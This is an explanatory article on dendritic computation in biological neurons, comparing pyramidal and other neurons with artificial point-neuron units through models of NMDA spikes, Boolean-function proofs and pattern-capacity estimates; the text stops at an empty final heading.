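# Dendritic computation and the computing power of neurons compared with artificial units

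## What separates a neuron with dendrites from an artificial unit?

Dendritic computation is the processing of signals within a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs. Each input arrives at a synapse, a contact with another neuron. In the brain's principal neurons, over 90 percent of synapses lie on dendrites, according to *Drawing Inspiration from Biological Dendrites to Empower Artificial Neural Networks* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2021). The signals travel from there to the soma, or cell body. If they raise the voltage near the soma far enough, the neuron produces an output spike, a brief all-or-none electrical pulse that runs along a single fibre, the axon, to other neurons. Recordings since the 1990s have shown that dendrites also amplify, suppress and combine signals, and produce their own spikes. Physiologists had long regarded them as passive cables that did little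 more than deliver inputs to the soma.

Artificial neural networks mostly leave out dendritic structure. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) observes that modern AI systems rely almost exclusively on the point neuron, a model neuron that has no spatial extent and adds up all its inputs in one place. How much this omission matters is disputed. Some neuroscientists equate one biological neuron with an entire artificial network, while sceptics equate it with a few artificial units. The answer affects estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain, and it depends heavily on what "equate" means.

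### The artificial unit

The standard artificial unit takes a list of numbers, forms one weighted sum and passes the result through one fixed function:

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The constant b, the bias, sets how easily the unit responds. The function f is usually simple, such as a sigmoid, which maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, or a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns positive sums unchanged and zero for negative ones. The amount each input adds to the sum never depends on the other inputs, and the formula has no term for where on the cell an input arrives.

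This arrangement goes back to McCulloch and Pitts (1943), who treated neurons as elements of logic in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They assumed that every synapse joins an axon to a soma, which leaves out the dendrites. Their neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a very short period, wherever on the cell those synapses sit, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing. Apart from the rule for inhibition, this is the formula above with whole-number weights, a bias equal to minus the threshold, and a step from 0 to 1 as f. McCulloch and Pitts knew that position affects how a neuron responds to electrical stimulation, but they stated that they chose the assumptions that made the calculus easiest.

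Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, added learning. His units fire when the algebraic sum of excitatory and inhibitory impulses reaches a threshold, so inhibition, which had previously blocked firing outright, now only reduces the sum. Each unit also has a "value", the strength of the impulses it sends out, which changes with activity. Later networks gave every connection its own adjustable weight and replaced the threshold step with graded functions, but each unit still computed a single sum. London and Häusser (2005), in *Dendritic Computation*, point out that on this view a neuron performs only one nonlinear operation, comparing the sum with a threshold, even if it has thousands of inputs.

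### One input through a pyramidal neuron

Most of the evidence on dendrites concerns the pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. A long apical dendrite rises from its soma and splits into a tuft of branches, while several shorter basal dendrites spread around its base. According to Hu and colleagues, the basal dendrites mainly receive sensory input on its way up through the cortex, while the apical dendrites mainly receive feedback from other regions. The usual benchmark is the large pyramidal neuron of layer 5, which collects input from all the cortical layers (Ramaswamy and Markram, 2015, *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*).

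*Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues, 2018) describes computer models of six pyramidal neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the human temporal cortex, each with about 30,000 excitatory synapses. The synapses sit on spines, small knobs that protrude from the dendrite. When a synapse becomes active, the transmitter glutamate opens channels called AMPA receptors for a couple of milliseconds, and the voltage in the head of the spine jumps by about 12.7 millivolts. The jump shrinks to 9.7 millivolts at the base of the spine and 0.3 millivolts at the soma.

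The loss occurs because a dendrite is a leaky cable, and its size depends steeply on where the synapse lies. Across the simulated spines, the reduction from spine head to soma ranged from 6-fold to 1,812-fold. The signal also spreads out in time, so a distant input reaches the soma later and less sharply than a near one. London and Häusser credit Wilfrid Rall, who developed the cable theory of dendrites, with recognizing in 1964 that the voltage at the soma therefore depends on the order in which synapses along a branch become active, even if the branch itself is entirely passive.

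An input's effect on the soma depends on how many neighbouring synapses are active. If few are, their small signals add roughly linearly and most of the voltage fades along the way. If about 20 synapses within 20 micrometres of dendrite are active together, the simulated branch produces an NMDA spike, a local voltage jump that far outlasts the inputs. In both cases, the signal that reaches the soma combines with those from other branches. Eyal and colleagues found that activating about 135 synapses simultaneously gave a 50% chance of an output spike.

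In the simulations, exciting the cell took an average of 133 synapses when inputs were scattered at random over the tree and 136 when they were in clusters of 20. Local spikes mostly made location matter more, rather than making the cell easier to excite. Clusters near the soma needed fewer synapses, while clusters far out, or two clusters on one branch, needed more. Clustered input was also more likely to set off a burst of output spikes. A weighted sum with one fixed weight per synapse cannot represent the difference between two clusters on one branch and two clusters on separate branches.

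The output spike starts near the soma and travels down the axon and back into the dendrites. The part that travels back, called the back-propagating action potential, weakens with distance but changes how the branches respond to further input. London and Häusser reproduce recordings by Larkum and colleagues that show the size of this effect in a layer 5 neuron. Injecting 2 nanoamperes into the distant apical dendrite was enough to trigger a large dendritic calcium spike. When the experimenters triggered an output spike at the soma at about the same time, 1.1 nanoamperes was enough, and the cell fired a burst of spikes. The neuron thus contains a feedback loop, which in an artificial network would require connections between units.

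### Where the nonlinearity comes from

Some departures from a plain sum need no special channels. The current through a synapse is I = g(V − E), where g is the conductance the synapse opens, V is the local voltage and E is the voltage at which the current stops, which is 0 millivolts for excitatory synapses in the model of Eyal and colleagues. If a branch starts at −86 millivolts and nearby synapses have already raised it to −43, a further synapse drives only half the current it would have driven alone. Inputs crowded onto one passive branch therefore saturate, while inputs on separate branches add almost linearly. An inhibitory synapse that opens a leak beside an excitatory one, or between it and the soma, also divides the excitatory signal and can cancel it, so that the branch delivers current only if excitation is present and inhibition is absent.

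NMDA spikes rest on a second kind of glutamate receptor. At resting voltage a magnesium ion plugs its channel, and only depolarisation drives the ion out. Eyal and colleagues used a standard expression for the unblocked fraction B:

B = 1 / (1 + 0.28 · [Mg²⁺] · e^(−γV))

with a magnesium concentration of 1 millimolar and γ fitted at 0.077 per millivolt. At −86 millivolts the formula gives about 0.5 percent. The 12.7 millivolts from a single active synapse raise that to little more than 1 percent, which is why one synapse alone hardly engages the mechanism. At −40 millivolts the fraction is about 14 percent and at −20 about 43 percent. Current through the open channels depolarises the branch further, which opens more of them, and past a certain number of synapses the process runs away until the voltage nears 0. The number varies a good deal with the branch. The average was 20 synapses with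 a standard deviation of 10, and 14 at the tips of dendrites.

Sodium and calcium spikes depend on channels that respond to voltage alone, without glutamate. The durations below combine figures from Hu and colleagues and from Chavlis and Poirazi. The plateau figures come from recordings in *Extrasynaptic Glutamate Receptor Activation as Cellular Bases for Dynamic Range Compression*.

| Event | What sets it off | Typical duration | Reach |
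|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation in a passive branch | Several excitatory synapses active close together | As long as the inputs last | The branch concerned |
| Sodium spike | Nearly synchronous input to one branch | 1–2 ms | Local; may fade before the soma |
| NMDA spike | Roughly 10–30 synapses within 20 micrometres (human model) | 50–150 ms | About 30 micrometres of branch |
| Calcium spike | Strong input to the apical tuft, or weaker input together with a back-propagating action potential | Tens to hundreds of ms | Much of the apical tree; can drive a burst of output spikes |
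| Plateau potential | Strong or repeated input, such as five shocks in a tenth of a second | About 260 ms | The whole branch |

NMDA spikes and plateaus differ in degree. In the recordings from layer 5 neurons, two electrical shocks near a basal dendrite produced an NMDA spike of 9.3 millivolts at the soma, and five shocks produced a plateau of 15.7 millivolts. NMDA spikes appeared in 19 of 20 dendrites, but plateaus appeared in only 7 of 19. *Spiny neurons of amygdala, striatum, and cortex use dendritic plateau potentials* describes the same change from spike to plateau, in which stronger stimulation causes the calcium signal to spread from the site of the input through the entire branch. Dendrites also contain potassium channels that oppose all of these events, so a branch that can produce a spike in a dish may not do so often in a living brain.

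The number of artificial units a neuron might be worth depends on how many separate events it can hold at once. Eyal and colleagues counted NMDA spikes as independent if the voltage at the branch point between them stayed below −40 millivolts. They searched for the arrangement of inputs that produced the most independent spikes, and found a maximum of about 25 in a human cell and about 14 in a rat cell. If each stretch of dendrite that can hold its own spike counts as a small unit feeding a final one at the soma, the neuron becomes a two-layer network. Hu and colleagues call the right size of these subunits an open question, with proposals ranging from single spines to whole dendritic regions.

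### Biophysical models

Much of the evidence about the power of single neurons comes from simulations like those of Eyal and colleagues. A biophysical model divides a neuron into many short compartments and computes the voltage in each. For compartment j the equation has the form

Cⱼ dVⱼ/dt = −(leak + channel + synaptic currents) + Σₖ (Vₖ − Vⱼ)/Rⱼₖ

where Cⱼ is the capacitance of the membrane, its ability to store charge, and the last term is the current that flows in from neighbouring compartments k through the resistance Rⱼₖ between them. The geometry comes from a microscope. Most of the remaining quantities are free parameters, which modellers adjust until the simulation matches recordings.

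Modelling human neurons takes a lot of adjustment. Eyal and colleagues traced six cells from surgically removed tissue and took the dimensions of spines from the brains of two people who had died in accidents. They estimated the strength of synapses from recordings of ten other pairs of cells, assuming that each connection had five contacts. To fit the NMDA receptors, they ran 60,000 optimisations from different starting points, kept the 100 best and chose a typical one. To fit the output spikes, they tuned 29 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm over 500 generations, scoring candidates on features such as the height, width and rate of spikes.

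The model built by Eyal and colleagues fits their measurements at the soma, but those measurements constrain its dendrites much less. Because they had no recordings from human dendrites, they put voltage-gated channels only in the soma and axon, so the simulated branches can produce NMDA spikes but not sodium or calcium spikes. Even a model with active dendrites may reproduce an effect but not its size. The back-propagating action potential lowered the threshold for a calcium spike by 45 percent in the layer 5 neuron that Larkum and colleagues studied, and by 65 percent in a simulated neuron that Schaefer and colleagues built to show the same behaviour, though a difference in the shape of the dendritic tree could explain part of that gap. An artificial network that matches a biophysical model therefore reproduces the modeller's choices as well as the biology.

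### What "qualitative difference" could mean

Writers on both sides often ask whether the difference between neurons and artificial units is qualitative. The word covers claims of very different strength.

The strongest claim for dendrites is that a neuron with them computes some function that no network of artificial units, however large, could compute. McCulloch and Pitts had already ruled out most versions of this claim. They proved that networks of their simple units can realise any finite logical condition on recent inputs, provided the condition is false when every input is silent. Suppose we divide time into small steps and record whether a spike reached each synapse in each step. The theorem then applies to any neuron whose output depends on a limited stretch of that record, whatever its dendrites do in between, though the matching network may be enormous and may produce its output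 later. McCulloch and Pitts also denied that such formal equivalence explains how the real cell works. Chavlis and Poirazi, who argue for the importance of dendrites, accept that networks of point neurons can perform the same nonlinear computations. To maintain that no network could match the neuron, one would have to hold that its output depends on infinitely fine differences in timing or voltage, which is hard to reconcile with the noise in real cells.

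A weaker claim is that the number of artificial units needed to replace one neuron, k, does not grow with the number of neurons in the brain network, N. If a group of units reproduces a neuron's output for every input, engineers can replace neurons with such groups one at a time, and the number of units each replacement needs does not depend on how many other neurons there are. With k fixed, a network a thousand times larger needs a thousand times as many units, whereas it would need a million times as many if k rose in proportion to N.

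The argument has two weak points. Small errors in each replacement might build up across a large network, requiring each replacement to be more accurate. Larger brains might also have more elaborate neurons, and there is some evidence for this: the human models had 25 independent NMDA spikes and the rat models had 14. But that is less than double, while the human cortex has hundreds of times as many neurons, and the comparison is based on six human and three rat models.

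The remaining possibility is that one neuron is worth a fixed number of units, k, which is the same in a worm-sized network and a human-sized one. Whether k is 5 or 1,000, the difference is only one of quantity, but it can still be large in practice. If k is 1,000, a brain-sized network needs a thousand times as much computation.

### Exchange rates need a purpose and a currency

The number k is how many artificial units are equivalent to one neuron, but people often quote it without the details needed to interpret it. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, writes that each neuron is "roughly equivalent in processing capacity to an entire 1990s-era neural network model". Networks of that period differed widely in size, and the sentence leaves open what the network would have to do to count as equivalent.

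Artificial units can be used to imitate a neuron, which means predicting its output spikes from its input spikes at a stated precision. The widely quoted figure of about 1,000 artificial neurons for one cortical neuron refers to this kind of imitation. Artificial units can also be used to do the neuron's useful work, by building a network that performs a task as well as the brain circuit does, whether or not any part of it behaves like a neuron. These two goals can require very different amounts of computation. For example, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes a vast number of operations per sum, while doing the sum directly takes one. A complete imitation also does the cell's work, so the useful work needs no more computation than the imitation. It may need far less, because much of what a cell does at the scale of milliseconds may be irrelevant to the task.

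The choice between counting units and counting parameters matters about as much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a neuron has 30,000 synapses and is replaced by 25 artificial units that each receive 1,200 of the inputs and pass their results to one more unit. By unit count, the neuron is equivalent to 26 artificial units. By parameter count, it is equivalent to almost exactly one, because the replacement has 30,051 weights and biases and a single unit with 30,000 inputs would have 30,001. If each of the 25 units received all 30,000 inputs, as in an ordinary fully connected layer, the replacement would have about 750,000 parameters, and the neuron would be equivalent to about 25 units by that measure.

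The number of operations per second also depends on the time step. A single unit with 30,000 inputs takes about 60,000 multiplications and additions for each update. That is 60 million operations per second at a thousand updates per second, which is enough to follow spikes to the millisecond, and 600,000 at ten updates per second. For the brain, the relevant measures are energy and volume. Chavlis and Poirazi argue that a network of point neurons would have to use more energy on spikes and more volume on cell bodies and wiring to do what dendrites do inside one cell. That would strongly favor the evolution of dendrites even if the network needed only about as many parameters as the single cell.

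## What can a neuron with dendrites compute that a single artificial unit cannot?

An artificial unit whose function f is a step outputs 1 if the weighted sum w·x reaches a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. If its inputs are also 0 or 1, the unit computes a Boolean function, which is a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible pattern of inputs. *Neurons with dendrites can perform linearly separable computations* (Cazé and Stimberg, 2021) defines a Boolean function as linearly separable if at least one set of weights and one threshold reproduce it. Geometrically, the input patterns are the corners of a cube with one dimension per input, and the unit cuts the cube with a flat surface. The function is separable if some cut leaves all the corners assigned 1 on one side and all the corners assigned 0 on the other.

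A unit with two inputs, each weighted 1, computes AND if its threshold is 2 and OR if its threshold is 1. No choice of weights and threshold lets it compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is active. If the four possible input pairs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, and a single unit can only separate the corners with one straight line. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that single-layer networks cannot compute XOR. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, many computer scientists blamed that proof for the slump in neural network research that lasted until the 1980s.

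XOR and its opposite are the only two-input functions that a single unit cannot compute. As the number of inputs grows, though, separable functions quickly become rare:

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Linearly separable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 94,572 |

### A function that needs two branches

One of the inseparable functions of four inputs is

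F = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄)

Suppose x₁ signals "red", x₂ "round", x₃ "long" and x₄ "yellow". A cell that computes F responds to something red and round, or long and yellow, but not red and long. Neuroscientists call this task the feature binding problem, because the cell has to detect which features occur together as well as which are present.

To compute F, a single threshold unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

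- w₁ + w₂ ≥ θ, because x₁ and x₂ together must switch it on
- w₃ + w₄ ≥ θ, because x₃ and x₄ together must switch it on
- w₁ + w₃ < θ, because x₁ and x₃ together must not
- w₂ + w₄ < θ, because x₂ and x₄ together must not

Adding the first two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ ≥ 2θ. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ < 2θ. The sum cannot be both, so no such unit exists. The proof allows weights of any size and either sign, so neither finer tuning nor inhibition helps. Replacing the step with a sigmoid or a ReLU does not help either, because these functions never decrease as the sum rises and so cannot reverse the order of two sums.

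Now suppose x₁ and x₂ are on one dendrite and x₃ and x₄ are on another. Each dendrite produces a local spike only if both of its inputs are active (a threshold of 2), and the soma fires if it receives at least one local spike (a threshold of 1). If x₁ and x₂ are active together, the first dendrite spikes and the cell fires. If only x₁ and x₃ are active, neither dendrite has enough input to spike, so the cell doesn't fire. The cell gives the right answer for all 16 input patterns with four equal synapses.

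The same construction works for any function in which adding an active input never turns a "yes" into a "no", provided the neuron has enough branches. Such a function can be written as a list of combinations of inputs that are each enough for a "yes", joined by OR. Each combination gets its own branch, which spikes only if all the inputs in the combination are active, and the soma again needs a spike from only one branch to fire. Some functions require a great many branches.

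### The two-layer model

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) tested whether this scheme describes a realistic cell in *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network*. They took a detailed biophysical model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, activated dozens of synapses in different arrangements over its apical dendrites, and tried to predict the firing rate from a short formula:

rate = g(α₁s(n₁) + α₂s(n₂) + … + α_K s(n_K))

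Here nⱼ is the number of active synapses on branch j, and s is a sigmoid describing the branch's response to them. The factor αⱼ sets how strongly the branch influences the soma, and g converts the total into a firing rate. The formula is a small artificial network with the branches as its hidden layer. It predicted the simulated rates better than a point neuron did, although it omits where on a branch the synapses lie and exactly when they become active.

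Support from real cells came a year later, when Polsky, Mel and Schiller (2004), in *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, stimulated pairs of sites on thin dendrites of rat cortical neurons. Nearby inputs on the same branch summed sigmoidally, so two together could have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Inputs on different branches summed linearly, as the two-layer model requires. Inputs far apart on the same branch also summed linearly, so a long branch may hold more than one subunit, or a subunit without sharp boundaries.

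The two-layer description fits some types of neuron but is unnecessary for others. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* (Tzilivaki, Kastellakis and Poirazi, 2019) applied it to models of fast-spiking basket cells, which are inhibitory neurons. Some dendrites of these cells amplify clustered input and others dampen it, so the network had two parallel hidden layers, one with a sigmoid and one with a function that grows more slowly than its input. It captured the variation in firing rate better than a linear network. *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (Ujfalussy and colleagues, 2018) fitted networks of different depths to a simulated granule cell of the cerebellum. The best fit, which was 95 percent accurate, had a single layer that summed all inputs linearly. Granule cells are so small that voltage spreads through them almost evenly, so their dendrites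 can hardly act separately. They are also the most numerous neurons in the human brain, so multiplying a figure for pyramidal neurons by the total number of neurons may give a misleading estimate.

### XOR in a single dendrite

The branches described so far never respond less strongly when more of their excitatory synapses are active. No number of such branches can compute XOR from excitatory inputs alone, because XOR requires a second active input to cancel the response to the first. With inhibition, two branches are enough. Input x₁ excites the first branch and inhibits the second, and x₂ does the reverse. Each branch then passes on its excitation only if the other input is silent. A neuron does not usually both excite and inhibit its targets, so this circuit needs extra neurons to deliver the inhibition.

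Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, found a mechanism that would need only one dendrite. In slices of human cortex, they injected steps of current into the dendrite and recorded the voltage there and at the soma. The dendrites produced brief spikes carried by calcium. Ordinary spikes are all-or-none, but these were largest when the current just reached threshold and shrank as it grew stronger.

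Suppose each of two inputs is just strong enough to reach the dendrite's threshold. Either input alone triggers a full spike, but both together exceed the optimal strength and trigger a weaker one. If the soma responds only to the full spike, the cell computes XOR. This requires each input's strength to be close to the threshold. If each were half as strong, the dendrite would spike only when both arrived together, and the cell would compute AND.

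Gidon and colleagues observed the shrinking spikes directly in living tissue, but the XOR result came from a computer model that Poirazi and Athanasia Papoutsi built to reproduce them. Nobody had shown a human neuron computing XOR on two streams of natural synaptic input. Poirazi told Quanta Magazine that two dendrites were already known to be enough for XOR, and asked why a cell would build more complicated units.

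An artificial unit can do the same if its activation function can fall as well as rise. Take s = x₁ + x₂ and f(s) = s(2 − s). The output is 0 for s = 0, 1 for s = 1 and 0 for s = 2, which is XOR. A single unit with a suitable activation function can also compute F, which the threshold unit could not. With weights 1, 1, 3 and 3, the patterns that should give "yes" produce sums of 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the rest produce 0, 1, 3 and 4. The unit computes F if its activation function is 1 at 2 and from 5 upwards, and 0 elsewhere.

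This method works for any Boolean function. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on give every input pattern its own sum, so a sufficiently intricate f can assign any output to any pattern. The claim that a single unit cannot compute XOR therefore applies only to units with the usual activation functions. The more general unit needs an f with many bends and weights that double with each input. As inputs are added, these weights soon become too large for a cell or a chip to hold precisely.

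Ordinary threshold units can also imitate the shrinking spike. One unit switches on at the threshold, a second switches on at a higher input level, and the next layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's. Imitating a dendritic subunit of the kind Gidon and colleagues describe therefore takes about two artificial units, compared with one for a subunit with a simple threshold.

### Passive dendrites and coarse synapses

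Dendrites that don't spike can also compute linearly inseparable functions, because the response of a passive branch saturates as more of its inputs become active. In the simplest idealisation, a branch outputs 1 if one or more of its inputs are active, so it computes OR. A soma with a high threshold can then combine the branches with AND.

To compute F in this way, rewrite it as

(x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₁ OR x₄) AND (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₄)

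In the passive cell, each bracket has its own branch and the soma's threshold is 4. Inputs x₁ and x₂ together reach all four branches, so the cell fires. Inputs x₁ and x₃ miss the last branch and deliver only 3, so the cell stays silent. The passive cell needs twice as many branches and synapses as the spiking version, and it responds best when its active inputs are scattered rather than clustered. Cazé and Stimberg note that a neuron with enough synapses and saturating dendrites can compute every function in which more input never turns a "yes" into a "no".

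The Purkinje cell, the large output neuron of the cerebellum, may work this way. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing feature binding through dendritic networks of a single neuron*, simulated a mouse Purkinje cell with 739 dendritic sections, by default without active channels. When several synapses on a thin branch were active together, the response at the soma was 49 percent smaller than the sum of the individual responses, compared with 15 percent smaller for a thick branch. The cell therefore needed widely scattered input to fire. They then treated 24 branches as separate subunits, assigned features to four of them, and reported that the cell could solve the feature binding problem. In another version, the cell fired only if a chosen pair of features appeared at the second and third of three time steps.

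Dendrites can also make separable functions cheaper. Cazé and Stimberg study a rule in which one dominant input must be active together with at least one of the others:

D = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃ OR … OR xₙ)

A single threshold unit can compute D, but only with very unequal weights. Let the weights be whole numbers and the smallest be 1. The unit must stay off when every input except x₁ is active. Those inputs contribute at least n − 1 in total, so the threshold must be at least n. But x₁ and the weakest other input must reach the threshold by themselves, so w₁ must be at least n − 1. With 1,000 inputs, w₁ must be at least 999. If each synapse is a simple on-off contact, x₁ needs at least 999 synapses.

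With two saturating dendrites, all the synapses can be equally strong. The dominant input, x₁, has one dendrite to itself, and all the others share the second. The soma has a threshold of 2, which it reaches only if both dendrites are active. Any input active alone has the same effect at the soma, so x₁ is dominant only because of its position.

Cazé and Stimberg checked the three-input case in a biophysical model with a soma and two passive dendrites, each 400 micrometres long. All the synapses were 350 micrometres from the soma and had the same strength. The neuron fired if the dominant input was active along with either of the others, but not if only the other two, which shared a dendrite, were active. Saturation was so severe that clustered synapses with a total conductance of 100 nanosiemens brought the soma only to −54 millivolts, while dispersed synapses totalling 10 nanosiemens brought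 it to −52.5.

The reduction from 999 synapses to 1 depends on perfect saturation, which real synapses do not provide. In the human neurons that Eyal and colleagues simulated, one synapse raised the voltage at the base of its spine by 9.7 millivolts, out of a maximum of about 86. Hundreds of inputs on the shared branch could therefore raise its voltage roughly nine times as much as one input could. The dominant input would then need roughly eight or nine well-separated synapses to outweigh them, which is still far fewer than 999. This estimate also assumes a purely passive branch. NMDA receptors would counteract the saturation by amplifying clustered input.

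An earlier search by Cazé, Teleńczuk and Destexhe (2016), in *Computing threshold functions using dendrites*, covered every function of a few inputs instead of one chosen rule. To compute all the separable functions of five inputs, a linear unit needed six synapses per input and a neuron with saturating dendrites needed two. With only one synapse per input, the linear unit could compute 81 functions of five inputs, because it can only vary which inputs are connected and how many of them must be active. The neuron with dendrites could compute 332, because it can also vary which inputs share a branch. This benefit is modest, at about two extra bits of choice, and it matters less for artificial networks than for synapses because artificial networks can usually store a weight to many binary digits.

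### How many patterns can a neuron learn?

A neuron's capacity is one measure of how much dendrites add in general, which proofs about particular functions do not show. Suppose a neuron with N inputs receives P random input patterns, each labeled "yes" or "no" by a coin toss. Its capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which some setting of its synapses almost always gets every label right.

For a linear unit with unrestricted weights the capacity is 2, and a counting argument that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows why. Let C(P, N) be the number of labellings of P patterns that the unit can produce, out of 2ᴾ. For simplicity, let the threshold be zero, so that the dividing surface passes through the origin, and assume that the patterns have no special alignment. Now add one more pattern. Every old labelling survives with at least one label for the newcomer. It survives with both labels if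 the dividing surface can swing exactly through the new pattern without crossing an old one. A surface that has to pass through a given point has one dimension less of freedom, so C(P, N − 1) of the labellings have this property. Hence

C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1)

The solution is twice the sum of the first N binomial coefficients of P − 1. When P = 2N, these are half of the coefficients in their row and add up to half of its total, so the unit can produce exactly half of all labellings. With two inputs and four patterns, for example, it can produce 8 of the 16. As N grows, the change from nearly all labellings to almost none becomes sharper and stays centred on two patterns per input.

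In a biological neuron, a synapse from an excitatory neuron can become stronger or weaker but cannot turn inhibitory, a restriction that artificial units do not have. Fixing the sign of a weight, for example w₁ ≥ 0, imposes a linear condition on the weights, just as requiring a pattern to fall on a given side of the surface does. The unit can satisfy 2N such conditions, so fixing N signs leaves room for only N patterns and lowers its capacity from 2 patterns per weight to 1.

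Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons*, calculate how far dendrites raise that value. In their model, N excitatory inputs are divided among K branches without overlap, an arrangement that physicists call a tree committee machine. Branch l first forms its own sum:

λₗ = √(K/N) · Σᵢ Wₗᵢxₗᵢ − √(N/K) · θ_d

The weights W cannot be negative, and the threshold θ_d stands for inhibition on the dendrite. The square roots keep the sums within a fixed range as the neuron grows. The branch then applies a nonlinear function g, and the soma fires if the summed outputs of all the branches exceed a second threshold. Lauditi and colleagues fitted g to the recordings of Polsky, Mel and Schiller. The function is zero for negative input, rises in proportion to the input up to 0.33, then climbs steeply and levels off at 1.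 Because no two branches share an input, the neuron has the same number of weights as the linear unit Lauditi and colleagues compare it with.

In theory, the gain depends strongly on the dendritic threshold. When θ_d is close to zero, the branches operate in the linear part of g and the capacity stays at 1. As θ_d rises, the sums spread over the steep and flat parts of g, and the capacity grows. The growth is proportional to θ_d if the branch outputs level off, but only logarithmic with ReLU branches, which never level off. These values are upper bounds, because the calculation assumes infinitely many branches and relies on an approximation that tends to overestimate capacity.

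Lauditi and colleagues therefore add an upper limit for realistic cells, (16/π)·√(log K), taken from work on branches with a sharp step and weights of either sign. They put it at 6 to 7 patterns per synapse for neurons with 30 to 100 branches, which matches base-10 logarithms. With the natural logarithms used in the paper's introduction, the formula gives about 9 to 11. Either way, the limit rises so slowly that doubling the number of branches barely changes it.

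A neuron also has to find suitable weights, and the measured gain was smaller when it had to learn them. Lauditi and colleagues trained a simulated neuron with 999 synapses on 27 branches by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce errors. At a dendritic threshold of 0.78, it learned about 2.4 patterns per synapse, against 1 for a linear neuron with the same restriction on signs. It also needed fewer steps to learn a set of patterns that both could learn, and made fewer errors when noise corrupted its inputs or weights. It also did better than the linear neuron on simple image tasks.

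Dendrites thus more than double the number of patterns that a neuron with only excitatory plastic synapses can learn. But a standard artificial unit, whose weights can take either sign, has a capacity of 2 patterns per weight. The trained neuron with 27 branches can learn about 20 percent more patterns per weight than that unit. This second comparison is the one needed to estimate how many artificial units a neuron is worth, though the comparison with fixed signs is more useful for understanding what dendrites contribute to a real cell.

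The model also predicts how many synapses will be silent, meaning they have a weight of zero. In a linear neuron with fixed signs that has learned as much as it can, half of the synapses are silent. In neurons with saturating dendrites, the calculated share rises to around 80 percent, and it reached 70 percent in simulations. In recordings from rat cortex, which Lauditi and colleagues (2024) discuss in an earlier version of the paper, only about 12 percent of pairs of pyramidal neurons were connected, which would correspond to 88 percent silent synapses. The dendritic model comes closer to that figure than the linear one, but could not reach it unless the stored patterns also had to withstand noise. When this requirement is strong, the linear model can reach the figure too, so the rarity of connections does not clearly favour either model.

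### When the wiring can change

The gains are much larger if a neuron learns by changing which inputs contact which branches. Poirazi and Mel (2001) analysed this kind of learning in *Impact of Active Dendrites and Structural Plasticity on the Memory Capacity of Neural Tissue*. They compared cells that sum over the whole dendritic tree with cells whose branches each have their own threshold, and calculated capacity from the number of distinguishable ways to place the synapses.

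For example, a neuron might have 10,000 equal synapses and be able to assign each one to any of 1,000 input fibres. If it sums all its inputs in one place, only the number of synapses from each fibre matters, and the number of possible arrangements corresponds to about 4,800 bits. If the synapses sit on 100 independent branches with 100 synapses each, it also matters which fibres share a branch, and the number of arrangements corresponds to about 47,000 bits, roughly ten times as much.

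The tenfold figure is compatible with the factor of 2.4 from Lauditi and colleagues because the two comparisons let the neuron adjust different things. In their simulations, the wiring was fixed and each weight could take any positive value, so the linear neuron could also be finely adjusted. In the counting example, every synapse has the same strength and the neuron can adjust only where the synapses go. An artificial unit with one weight for each of the 1,000 fibres would need about 47 bits per weight to have as many possible settings as the branched cell has arrangements, more than the 32 or fewer that artificial networks normally use. How much real neurons use the extra arrangements depends on whether synapses form and disappear in a way that sorts inputs onto particular branches.

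### A limit on learnable functions

Random patterns test a neuron on a small sample of its possible inputs. A stricter test fixes the output for every possible pattern, which requires the neuron to reproduce an entire random Boolean function. *Bounds on the computational complexity of neurons due to dendritic morphology*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, reports simulations of this test with different dendritic trees. As the number of inputs passed a critical value, a neuron switched sharply from being able to learn most random functions to being unable to learn most of them. The overall size of the dendritic tree predicted this critical value better than any other feature.

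Such a limit must exist because there are 2^(2ⁿ) Boolean functions of n inputs, and a device with B bits of adjustable settings can produce at most 2ᴮ of them. It cannot learn most functions once 2ⁿ exceeds B. If a neuron had 30,000 synapses storing 5 bits each, which is a generous estimate, it would have 150,000 bits. Since 2¹⁸ is about 262,000, it could not learn most functions of 18 inputs, whatever happened in its dendrites. Ten times as many bits would raise the limit by only three or four inputs. The same arithmetic applies to a network of artificial units, so having a limit does not distinguish neurons from networks, though where the limit falls could be used to compare them.

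The shape of the dendritic tree mattered as well as its size. Trees modelled on basal dendrites could compute a larger share of the functions, while trees modelled on apical dendrites were quicker to retrain from one function to another. Each type could learn some functions that the other could not. The study concludes that real neurons are far more computationally complex than the usual models assume. This follows if the usual model is a single linear threshold unit, which cannot compute two of the 16 functions of two inputs, but the result does not show that a small network of such units would fail to match a real neuron.

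### What networks of simple units can do

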